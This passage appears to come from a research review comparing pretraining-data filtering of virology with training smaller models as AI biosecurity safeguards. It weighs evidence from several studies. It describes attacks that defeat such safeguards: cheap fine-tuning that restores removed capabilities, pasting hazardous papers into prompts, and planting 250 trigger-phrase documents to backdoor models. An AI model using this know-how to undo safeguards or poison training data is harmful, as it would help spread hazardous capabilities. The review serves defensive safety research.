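| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

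All four filters lowered the cloze score to about chance, but the multiple-choice score stayed 9 to 12 points above chance. The filtered models may have kept some knowledge, or hints in the answer options may still have raised their scores. When the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra practice on multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the drop in multiple-choice scores after filtering.

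General ability hardly changed. The weak filter seems to have raised the average score, almost entirely because the score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. The LAMBADA score also rose by almost ten points when the unfiltered model was trained on multiple-choice questions, so the test seems very sensitive to small changes in training. The higher average is therefore not good evidence that removing virology makes a model better at reading.

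These models were weak by commercial standards. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it got about half of the full WMDP biology test right. The results do not show whether a model with much better reasoning could infer the missing knowledge from neighbouring parts of biology.

### Attempts to restore the knowledge

The team tested whether the effects of filtering would last by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 papers it had used to design the filter. This is a severe test because few attackers would have such a well-matched collection. The longest runs took 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards developers add after training.

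The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models' hazardous capabilities did not increase. A safeguard that fails under harmless fine-tuning is of little use for open-weight models, because people fine-tune them for innocent reasons all the time.

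Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result less favourably. They treat 10,000 steps as the upper end of what it takes to recover the lost performance, whereas *Deep Ignorance* gives it as the length of the longest attack tried. They estimate that one such run costs about $50. The compute is cheap on either interpretation, and the *Deep Ignorance* team concedes that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably manage thousands.

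Obtaining the data may be the stronger barrier for an attacker. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the team expects dangerous material to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. It is unknown how much data an attacker needs or how good it must be. An attacker who already has the right papers avoids most of this barrier.

An attacker who has a relevant document may not need to fine-tune the model. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers and put the matching abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, much as small models do when they have a passage to read. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence in the study worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied a document.

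### Why Anthropic's effect looks small

Anthropic ran a similar experiment and appears to have got a much weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model from scratch. It answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. That is a fall of 2.9 points, against 7.6 and 9.0 for the two main filters in *Deep Ignorance*.

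Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the filter removed a third of that margin:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The same calculation for the *Deep Ignorance* multiple-choice scores gives 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. By this measure, the two studies' results are fairly close.

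If a model can answer some questions and picks at random on the rest, a score of 33.7% means that it could answer about 12% of the questions, and 30.8% means about 8%. Chen and colleagues do not report removing the questions that a model can answer from the options alone, so part of the remaining score may not reflect knowledge.

They also chose a cautious filter threshold, at which scores did not fall significantly on any of their tests of harmless abilities. A stricter threshold would have made the model safer but less useful. The tests covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and natural science. Natural science scores were the first to fall under stricter filtering, and the mathematics results were noisy.

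Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the fall is probably real. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could be between about 22% and 44%. The experiment is decent evidence that a filter can remove some hazardous knowledge with few side effects, but weak evidence about models capable enough to be a concern, because the unfiltered model already scored close to chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

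In protein models, too, the effect of filtering depends on how capable the unfiltered model was. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with and without viral proteins and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. They did not need a classifier to find the viral proteins, because a public database records which organism each protein comes from. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for other proteins. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, a family whose sequences the unfiltered models predicted especially well. It was only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so the filter would have been of almost no use to a developer worried about influenza, despite the larger average drop.

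### Choosing a threshold

A filter's recall is the share of relevant documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are relevant. A stricter filter, which discards documents at a lower score, has higher recall but usually lower precision.

The invented corpus from the audit has 100 million documents, of which 900,000 are relevant to the hazardous task. In this example, it also contains 5 million benign documents on biology and medicine, and all the wrongly removed documents come from these. The strict filter's precision and recall are those of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist on test data that included web pages. The other precision and recall values are made up.

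| | Loose filter | Middle filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Precision | 90% | 75% | 44% |
| Relevant documents removed | 540,000 | 810,000 | 882,000 |
| Relevant documents left in | 360,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Benign documents removed | 60,000 | 270,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Share of benign biology and medicine removed | 1.2% | 5.4% | 22% |

Going from the loose filter to the middle one removes 270,000 more relevant documents and 210,000 more benign ones, a loss many developers would accept. The strict filter removes only another 72,000 relevant documents but about 850,000 more benign ones, or about twelve benign documents for each relevant one. That might be justified for an open-weight model, which can't be recalled once released. A company that sells hospitals access to its model through an API would probably stop at the middle filter and rely on its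 other safeguards.

A filter's precision may be lower on web data than on the test data. More than a third of the documents in the *Deep Ignorance* test data were relevant, but relevant documents are much rarer on the web, so a larger share of the documents a filter flags there will be harmless. In the main training stage, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents, while the full pipeline with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94%. If the classifier's decisions at that threshold were correct, about one in nine of the documents flagged by the blocklist was relevant.

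The weak filter made some obvious mistakes, such as discarding a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short. It also wrongly discarded documents that would matter more to users, such as an entry on combining antibiotics and a review of the causes of Crohn's disease.

A classifier can score well on a test and still filter poorly. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest at 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. When they used the two in sequence, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter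 failed because real web pages differed too much from their test documents, which language models had written. A developer should therefore also judge a filter by training a small model on the data it keeps.

#### Removing words instead of documents

Part of the trade-off comes from having to keep or discard whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the related subject they wanted to keep. An article on growing vegetables that mentions food poisoning would lose the words about illness and keep the rest.

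Experiments on models with 521 million parameters varied the share of training tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens reduced biology ability less than removing whole documents. The document classifier had a higher F1 score on its own task (0.94) than the token classifier had on its task (0.89), so the advantage of removing tokens seems to come from the smaller unit. Heavier filtering still made the models worse at everything.

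Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random to see how much accuracy mattered. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. But a poor classifier could still be useful at a very strict threshold, provided the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining text.

Widening the filter to neighbouring subjects may add little protection against fine-tuning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia after removing either biology articles alone or biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles. Restoring its biology capability took 85 million tokens of fine-tuning with the narrower filter and 92 million with the wider one.

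### The documents a filter misses

Even the strict filter in the example leaves 18,000 relevant documents in the training data. Shilov and colleagues warn that these remaining documents may matter more as models grow. Part of their evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on over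 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

If hazardous facts behaved this way, filters would have to improve as training corpora grew. A filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents leaves ten times as many in a corpus ten times as large, while the number needed to teach the model would stay the same. To leave fewer than 250 in the example, the filter would need a recall of 99.97%.

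However, the comparison is loose. All 250 planted documents taught the same simple rule about a phrase that the model saw nowhere else, while thousands of missed virology papers would cover many different facts, each of which might appear in only a few papers. Training on clean text after the attack also weakened a similar backdoor.

In the Hubble experiments, the number of copies a model needed to learn a fact was not constant either. Larger models needed fewer copies, but the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. Developers usually increase model size and corpus size together, so the two effects oppose each other.

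Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of documents that a filter misses by training a very small model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They filtered out the Spanish stories but deliberately let some through. The model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few got past the filter. But every Spanish story teaches the same grammar and vocabulary, so the result is a better guide to learning a broad skill than to learning a rare fact about a virus. The researchers' alternative to filtering confines unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer can later delete.

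Rathi and Radford give the best reply to the concern. Their token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, so it must have let through a good deal of medical text, yet filtering became more effective as their models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the trend could reverse in much larger models that can piece together a capability from a little leftover text or a few examples in the prompt. Even then, they argue, the model would have to reason at length about the hazardous subject, which would give a monitor more to detect, though this helps only the developer of a closed model.

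The most dangerous documents that a filter misses are probably those that repeat the same facts. After filtering, a developer could search the remaining data for groups of these documents and remove them by hand, which would remove fewer harmless documents than lowering the filter's threshold for the whole dataset.

### Less data to train on

Filtering leaves less text to train on, but both language-model studies replaced what they removed. The *Deep Ignorance* team repeated some of the remaining text, and Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find has no larger pool to draw from. Removing 8% or 9% of documents is a modest loss in volume, but much of what a biology filter removes is scientific writing, which is scarcer than ordinary web text.

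Besides filtering the training data, the *Deep Ignorance* team tried to mislead the model with false information. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors and added these versions to the final stage of training. The false papers gave little protection against fine-tuning attacks and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that they made the model familiar enough with the subject's style and vocabulary to guess better.

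*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) challenges filtering more generally. Developers normally discard most of the raw web because they consider it low quality. The paper compares training on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with training on five filtered versions of that sample. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text. Large models even benefited somewhat from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

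For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would start to outperform text selected by a standard filter at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Quality filters still help with less compute, but the best filter keeps more of the text as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best share to keep at 3% for a run of 10^20 operations and 30% for one of 10^23.

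Mohri and colleagues studied quality filters and measured general prediction, which almost any extra text can improve, so their findings don't support keeping hazardous documents. The findings still matter for hazard filtering because if developers loosen their quality filters, their hazard filters will have to search far more text, and messier text.

### Other languages and computer code

Much of that extra text will not be in English. Only 28% of the sample in the study by Mohri and colleagues passed a standard English-language filter, whereas *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on a mainly English corpus and its classifier only on English. The classifier seems to have struggled with even a little French, since it discarded a set of translation exercises that included a sentence about monitoring droughts.

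The opposite mistake, missing hazardous text, is more dangerous. A hazardous paper in Spanish might contain too few English terms to trigger the blocklist, although names of viruses and genes are often the same in both languages. A model can also learn more than one would expect from small amounts of foreign text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through them. A developer with a multilingual corpus should measure recall separately in each major language, which requires labelled examples in each.

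Computer code presents a different problem, because the same knowledge can make software safer or help someone attack it. The online essay *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposes removing known software flaws, methods of exploiting them and hacking tools from training data. A commenter on the essay objected that the resulting model would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would put that code on the internet anyway.

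The essay's author replied that material on common mistakes and how to avoid them should stay, because programmers need it. They have little use for material on attack techniques, or on the defences that operating systems and compilers apply automatically. The commenter was persuaded. The distinction seems sound for a tool that only writes code, but less so for one that reviews it, since a reviewer has to judge whether someone could exploit a mistake. The exchange contains no measurements. Filtering is also less promising here because, as with a smaller model, users can paste in the code they want examined.

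### Filtering and refusals

A developer will normally still want a filtered model to refuse hazardous requests, if only so that it does not invent an answer. Research on toxic language suggests that filtering could make this harder. Researchers varied the amount of toxic text in the pretraining data, trained the models to behave well, and tested how they responded to toxic prompts. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, models that saw less toxic text produced less of it, but were worse at recognising it and harder to align on toxic queries. One explanation is that a model must represent bad behaviour clearly before it can be trained to avoid it.

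The *Deep Ignorance* team examined two such models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The models' developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from one model's training data but not the other's. The team attacked both models and used GPT-4o to grade their replies to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but much easier to corrupt by putting examples of compliance in the prompt.

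Rathi and Radford got a better result with medicine. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat, to refuse consumer health questions while answering ordinary requests as usual. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the refusal training three times with different random starting points.

| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
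|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a blank marker | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible, but not used as prediction targets | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Almost as often as health questions |

The favourable result therefore applies only to filtering by token. The model trained without medical tokens was the best at learning which questions to refuse, while the model trained without medical documents could barely tell which to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic both filtered by document, and neither tested refusals on the resulting models.

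Rathi and Radford think medicine differs from toxicity because a filtered model can treat unfamiliar medical words as a signal to refuse. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model trained without it has still seen those words elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance* similarly distinguishes knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small set of documents, from tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

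The tests also differed in difficulty. *Deep Ignorance* tested the toxicity-filtered models by trying to break them, whereas Rathi and Radford asked their models plain questions, and those models might have done worse under attack.

A model that refuses questions because they are unfamiliar can also refuse legitimate users. Rathi and Radford could distinguish medical from non-medical text in the filtered models' internal activity almost as well as in an unfiltered model's, but they had much more trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on data with virology filtered out might similarly refuse a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, because both ask about topics that rarely appeared in its training data.

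## Comparing the two interventions on one scale

Suppose one developer filters virology out of a large model's training data and another trains a much smaller model on everything. If the two models predict virology papers equally well, both methods have achieved the same reduction, and the choice between them depends on how much other capability each model lost. To compare the methods, one finds the size of unfiltered model that matches the filtered model in the forget domain (here, virology), then compares the two models in the retain domain (the knowledge meant to be kept). Experiments on language models have measured the matching size and provide some evidence about the retain domain. A study of protein models varied both size and filtering, so it comes closest to a full comparison.

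### Compute slowdown

Researchers usually express the match in compute:

compute slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

Here C(filtered) is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C(unfiltered) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss in the forget domain. If the slowdown is 30, an unfiltered model reaches that loss with a thirtieth of the compute.

Rathi and Radford measured this for medicine, using models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated each model's loss on PubMed articles, on biology preprints, and on physics, mathematics and philosophy papers. For the unfiltered models, they plotted medical loss against training compute with a logarithmic scale on both axes. The points follow a nearly straight line, which corresponds to

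loss ∝ C^(−α)

where α is the steepness of the line. They then found the compute at which the line reaches each filtered model's loss.

For the largest models, removing whole medical documents caused a slowdown of about 30×, while replacing individual medical tokens with a blank marker caused a slowdown of more than 7,000×. Both slowdowns increased steadily with model size.

The token filter did so much better partly because medical text is spread across many documents. The document classifier marked only 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% contained at least one medical token. More than half of the documents therefore contained some medical text and stayed in the training data. The document filter also removed harmless text, as about half of the tokens it discarded were not medical.

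### From compute to parameters

A developer choosing between models needs the answer in parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Rathi and Radford trained their models compute-optimally, meaning with the mix of size and data that gives the lowest loss for the compute, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens then grows in step with the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size:

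size ratio = √(compute slowdown)

| Filter on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Compute slowdown | Size ratio | Matching unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | About 30 | 5.5 | About 330 million parameters |
| Medical tokens replaced by a blank marker | Over 7,000 | 84 | About 22 million parameters |

The document filter thus had the same effect on medical loss as making the model 5.5 times smaller. The larger gpt-oss model has almost exactly 5.5 times as many total parameters as the smaller one.

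The 330-million figure lies well within the range of sizes that Rathi and Radford trained. The 22-million figure does not. Their smallest model in the comparison, with 61 million parameters, used about (1,816 / 61)² ≈ 890 times less compute than the largest, so a slowdown of 7,000 requires extending the line about eight times further in compute than the data go. (The paper also describes a 13-million-parameter model, but as part of a classifier.)

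Extending the straight line probably overstates the slowdown. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss remains at any size, and a curve that allows for this is steeper than a straight line at the small end. On such a curve, an unfiltered model would need more than 22 million parameters to match the filtered one. Parameter counts also mean little at that scale, because in this design a table with one entry for each of about 100,000 vocabulary items would take up more than nine-tenths of the model. It is safer to conclude that the token-filtered model did worse on medical text than an unfiltered model 30 times smaller, which implies a slowdown of roughly 900-fold or more.

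Filtering only the later part of a training run still helps, but in models with up to 521 million parameters, starting the token filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. By the square rule, the late start makes the matching unfiltered model about three times larger.

### How large the gap between the filters really is

The token filter was more effective than the document filter, by a factor of more than 230 if the figures are taken literally. The difference was smaller in other tests of the same models.

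Loss is an especially favourable measure for token filtering, because it measures how well the model predicts medical words, and the filter keeps the model from being trained to predict them. Rathi and Radford also removed non-medical tokens from their test articles, using the same labelling method that produced the filter's training examples. They recognise that loss favours one version of token filtering, so they also tested their largest models on medical questions.

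On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filter scored around chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of these exams and on the medical part of MMLU, but a test cannot show a 230-fold difference when both scores are close to chance.

The filters differed more clearly on open-ended questions. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Some of the token-filtered models' answers were nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The document filter had a milder effect. Asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model wrote fluently about food poisoning but named the wrong microbes and toxins as the cause.

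Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the largest filtered models until they matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. This took about nine times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering. Token filtering was stronger on most of these tests, but a developer worried about fine-tuning should expect its advantage to be closer to ninefold than 230-fold.

All of these figures depend on labels that cover nearly all the relevant data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) labelled only half of the training data for an 800-million-parameter model and treated the rest as general text, so the filter missed many of the documents it was meant to catch. On the filtered subjects, the model reached the loss that an unfiltered model of the same size reached after 85% of its training, a slowdown of only about 1.2.

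### What the smaller model gives up

The filtered model and the smaller model matched to it perform equally only in the forget domain. In the retain domain, the filtered model keeps most of the benefit of its larger size.

Rathi and Radford found that neither filter noticeably lowered scores on MMLU questions about other sciences or the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. They also tried their question sets on smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the results to be informative. A developer who replaced the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model with an unfiltered 330-million-parameter model would probably get much worse answers on any subject.

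In larger models, the loss might be similar to the 12-point gap between the two gpt-oss sizes on Li's line for obscure facts. Document filtering would avoid most of that loss if it worked as well in large models as in these small ones.

Roland and colleagues measured the side effects of filtering in terms of training compute. They trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For each of five filtered models, they left out a different combination of these collections. On the general text, the filtered models reached the loss that the unfiltered model had reached after 99% of its training, so filtering raised the loss about as much as stopping training 1% early.

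By contrast, a model 5.5 times smaller, trained compute-optimally, has had only a thirtieth of the compute for every subject. The two studies used different data and a slightly different measure, and the collections that Roland and colleagues removed totaled only about 1% of the size of the general data. A filter that discards 18% of documents, as the medical one did, could do more harm to performance on other subjects. The harm could also be greater for a developer who is running out of text, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models can benefit even from pages that quality filters reject. Even so, a filter would have to harm other subjects far more than either study found before shrinking the model became the less harmful way to reach the same loss.

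### Protein models that varied both size and filter

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, published the most direct comparison in October 2026. They trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the ESM-2 design. At each size they trained one model on the full data and others on filtered versions. One filter removed every viral protein, which made up 0.9% of the sequences. A broader filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%.

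The models were tested in two main ways. The first measured their loss when filling in missing parts of viral protein sequences. The second was mutation prediction, in which a model ranks mutations by their likely effect on a protein. The mutation prediction score is the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss, viral proteins removed | Rise in viral loss, similar proteins also removed | Change in viral mutation score, viral proteins removed |
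|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

The filter made almost no difference in the smallest models. The change in mutation prediction was statistically significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size.

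From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's viral mutation score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filtered model kept 36% of the unfiltered model's gain (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, it kept 99% (96% to 103%).

These percentages can be turned into a rough matching size. The square rule does not apply, because every model trained on the same 315 billion tokens, but the sizes can be compared directly. If the unfiltered model's viral score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size, 36% of the way from 8 million to 3 billion parameters is

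8 million × (3,000 / 8)^0.36 ≈ 68 million

An unfiltered model with about 70 million parameters would then match the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on viral mutations. If non-viral scores rise in the same way, the smaller model would keep only about 36% of the non-viral gain, compared with 99% for the filtered model.

This estimate is very uncertain. The confidence interval alone for the matching size runs from about 17 million to 280 million parameters. The estimate also assumes a straight line, and if non-viral scores level off at moderate sizes, the smaller model would lose less than estimated. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs could affect the results.

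#### One family accounts for most of the effect

When only viral proteins were removed from the training data, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's total rise in loss on viral sequences. The next-highest family accounted for less than 7%. These figures include only families with at least 20 test sequences.

Retroviruses were also the only family in which mutation scores fell by clearly more than chance, with an interval from 0.203 to 0.481 over six experiments. The flaviviruses, which include dengue and Zika, showed a drop of 0.294, but with only three experiments the interval included zero.

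The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering could worsen predictions most there. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss by 0.361 on a group of human-infecting viruses that contains most of the retroviruses. It raised the loss by 0.070 on viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens and by 0.008 on influenza A.

The matching size of 70 million parameters is therefore an average that may not be accurate for any particular virus. For retroviruses, the matching model is probably smaller. For influenza A, the filtered and unfiltered models performed almost equally poorly, so we can learn little about either intervention from comparing them. A developer should calculate the match separately for each hazard, using only test items about that hazard.

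### Why filtering has more effect on larger models

In all three studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Roland and colleagues found this in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, when they kept virology in the data and removed the other three specialised collections. They had only one run at each of the two largest sizes, but the trend agrees with the other studies.

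They suggest this happens because small models mostly learn things that every subject shares. A small model gets better at reading cybersecurity papers mainly by learning grammar, common words and the usual form of a scientific article. It can learn all of these from other papers, so filtering out the cybersecurity papers has little effect on it. A larger model has already learned the general patterns, so more of its improvement comes from facts found only in the specialised papers. This fits the thresholds in the biography experiments, where small models learned almost none of the rare facts even when the data contained them.

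The protein models changed in a similar way during training. Over the last third of training at 650 million parameters, viral loss fell by 0.037 for the unfiltered model and by 0.010 for the model with the broader filter. The filtered model had apparently learned most of what it could about viruses from non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models for less than a third as long as the original ESM-2 models were trained, and they expect longer training would have widened the gap.

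Larger models also learned more from related data. Removing the non-viral lookalikes as well as the viral proteins left the filter's effect almost unchanged at 8 million parameters but increased it by half at 3 billion. A developer who reuses a small model's filter on a much larger model may therefore need to widen the filter.

A growing slowdown does not mean that the filtered model is getting worse at the hazardous subject. If loss in the forget domain falls as C^(−α) without the filter and as C^(−β) with it, and β is smaller than α, then

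compute slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

matching unfiltered compute ∝ C^(β/α)

The slowdown and the size of the matching unfiltered model both grow with C. Suppose β is half of α, and a developer makes the document-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model 100 times larger. The slowdown rises from 30 to 3,000, but the matching unfiltered model also grows, from 330 million parameters to 3.3 billion. If an unfiltered model with 2 billion parameters were already dangerous, the larger filtered model would be dangerous too. These exponents are invented, but the filtered protein models did keep improving on viral proteins as they grew. A developer should therefore compare the matching size with a known dangerous size, and not treat a high slowdown alone as a sign of safety.

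### What it costs to undo the filter

A filtered large model and the small model that matches it also differ in what an attacker can turn them into. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That argument depends on how much compute or money someone would need to restore the missing capability.

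Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the removed viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They measured the compute in exaFLOPs (10^18 arithmetic operations) and assumed that an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4. For models trained with the broader filter, the table gives the cost of restoring the loss on the group that recovered most slowly, mainly viruses that infect bacteria.

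| Parameters | Recovery compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Below 0.04 exaFLOPs | Below $0.15 |
| 35 million | Below 0.04 exaFLOPs | Below $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The figures are ranges because Maiwald and colleagues scored the models infrequently during fine-tuning. At 3 billion parameters, even the top of the range is less than half a percent of the compute used in the original training.

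Performance on some groups of greater concern recovered with less compute. At 650 million parameters, recovery took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for the listed dangerous pathogens and no more than 0.6 for the other human-infecting viruses and influenza A. Restoring mutation prediction also took less compute, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model, or about $16 to $23.

These costs exclude finding and preparing the sequences. That work adds little for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public, but for text it could be the larger part of the cost.

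Larger models cost more to restore because, although they learned faster from each batch of viral sequences, they had a wider gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but almost anyone who can do the fine-tuning could afford the highest cost they measured.

Rathi and Radford's larger filtered language models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, than their smaller ones. This is less encouraging than the protein results, where that share grew with model size. The difference may be partly because the larger language models also trained on more data, while all the protein models trained on the same amount.

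Fine-tuning on data unrelated to viruses can also raise a filtered model's viral score. Maiwald and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the broader filter on laboratory data about mutations in non-viral proteins. Its viral score rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter still had an effect. But if a developer had set a fixed limit on the viral score, an ordinary user's harmless fine-tuning could bring the model most of the way back to the level that filtering was meant to prevent.

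### Why equal loss need not mean equal danger

Loss is an average, so a small model and one trained on filtered data can have the same loss but make different mistakes. Matching them by loss means assuming that they fail in the same way.

Suppose 90% of the tokens in a virology paper are ordinary words and 10% are specialist terms. The losses below are invented. The last column converts the loss on specialist terms into the probability a model typically assigns to the correct term, e^(−loss).

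| | Loss on ordinary words | Loss on specialist terms | Average loss | Typical probability of the right term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, unfiltered | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.0% |
| Large model, filtered | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.7% |
| Small model, unfiltered | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.1% |

The filtered model and the small one have the same average loss, but the small model is about six times as likely to produce the right term, because it is slightly worse at everything while the filtered model is much worse at the hazardous material. The small model could therefore be more dangerous when a user asks about the failed virus experiment and supplies no other information.

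Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model whose specialised knowledge they had confined to separate parts. When they switched one part off, most of the extra loss came from a small set of specialist tokens. Rathi and Radford largely avoided the problem by scoring only the medical tokens in their test articles, and a developer can do the same.

The comparison may reverse if the user supplies the facts. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use hazardous information placed in the prompt. A large filtered model that reads and reasons well may make much better use of a pasted paper than a small model with the same loss on virology, so a developer should compare the two with and without documents in the prompt.

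Fine-tuning widens the difference further. After fine-tuning, the filtered protein models were about as good at viral proteins as unfiltered models of the same size, and usually better on one test. An attacker who fine-tunes the filtered 3-billion-parameter model can therefore expect roughly the capability of an unfiltered model of that size. The unfiltered 70-million-parameter model would also improve with more viral data, but its size would probably keep it well below that level. None of these studies fine-tuned a filtered model and its smaller match side by side, so the size of the resulting gap is unknown.

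Even if a smaller model and a filtered model were equally capable, it would be uncertain how dangerous they were. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects a change in a protein model's loss or mutation score to a change in biological risk. A drop of 0.124 in the viral mutation score might prevent someone from producing a harmful design, or it might only require them to test a few more candidates in the laboratory.

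## Combining the interventions, and alternatives to both

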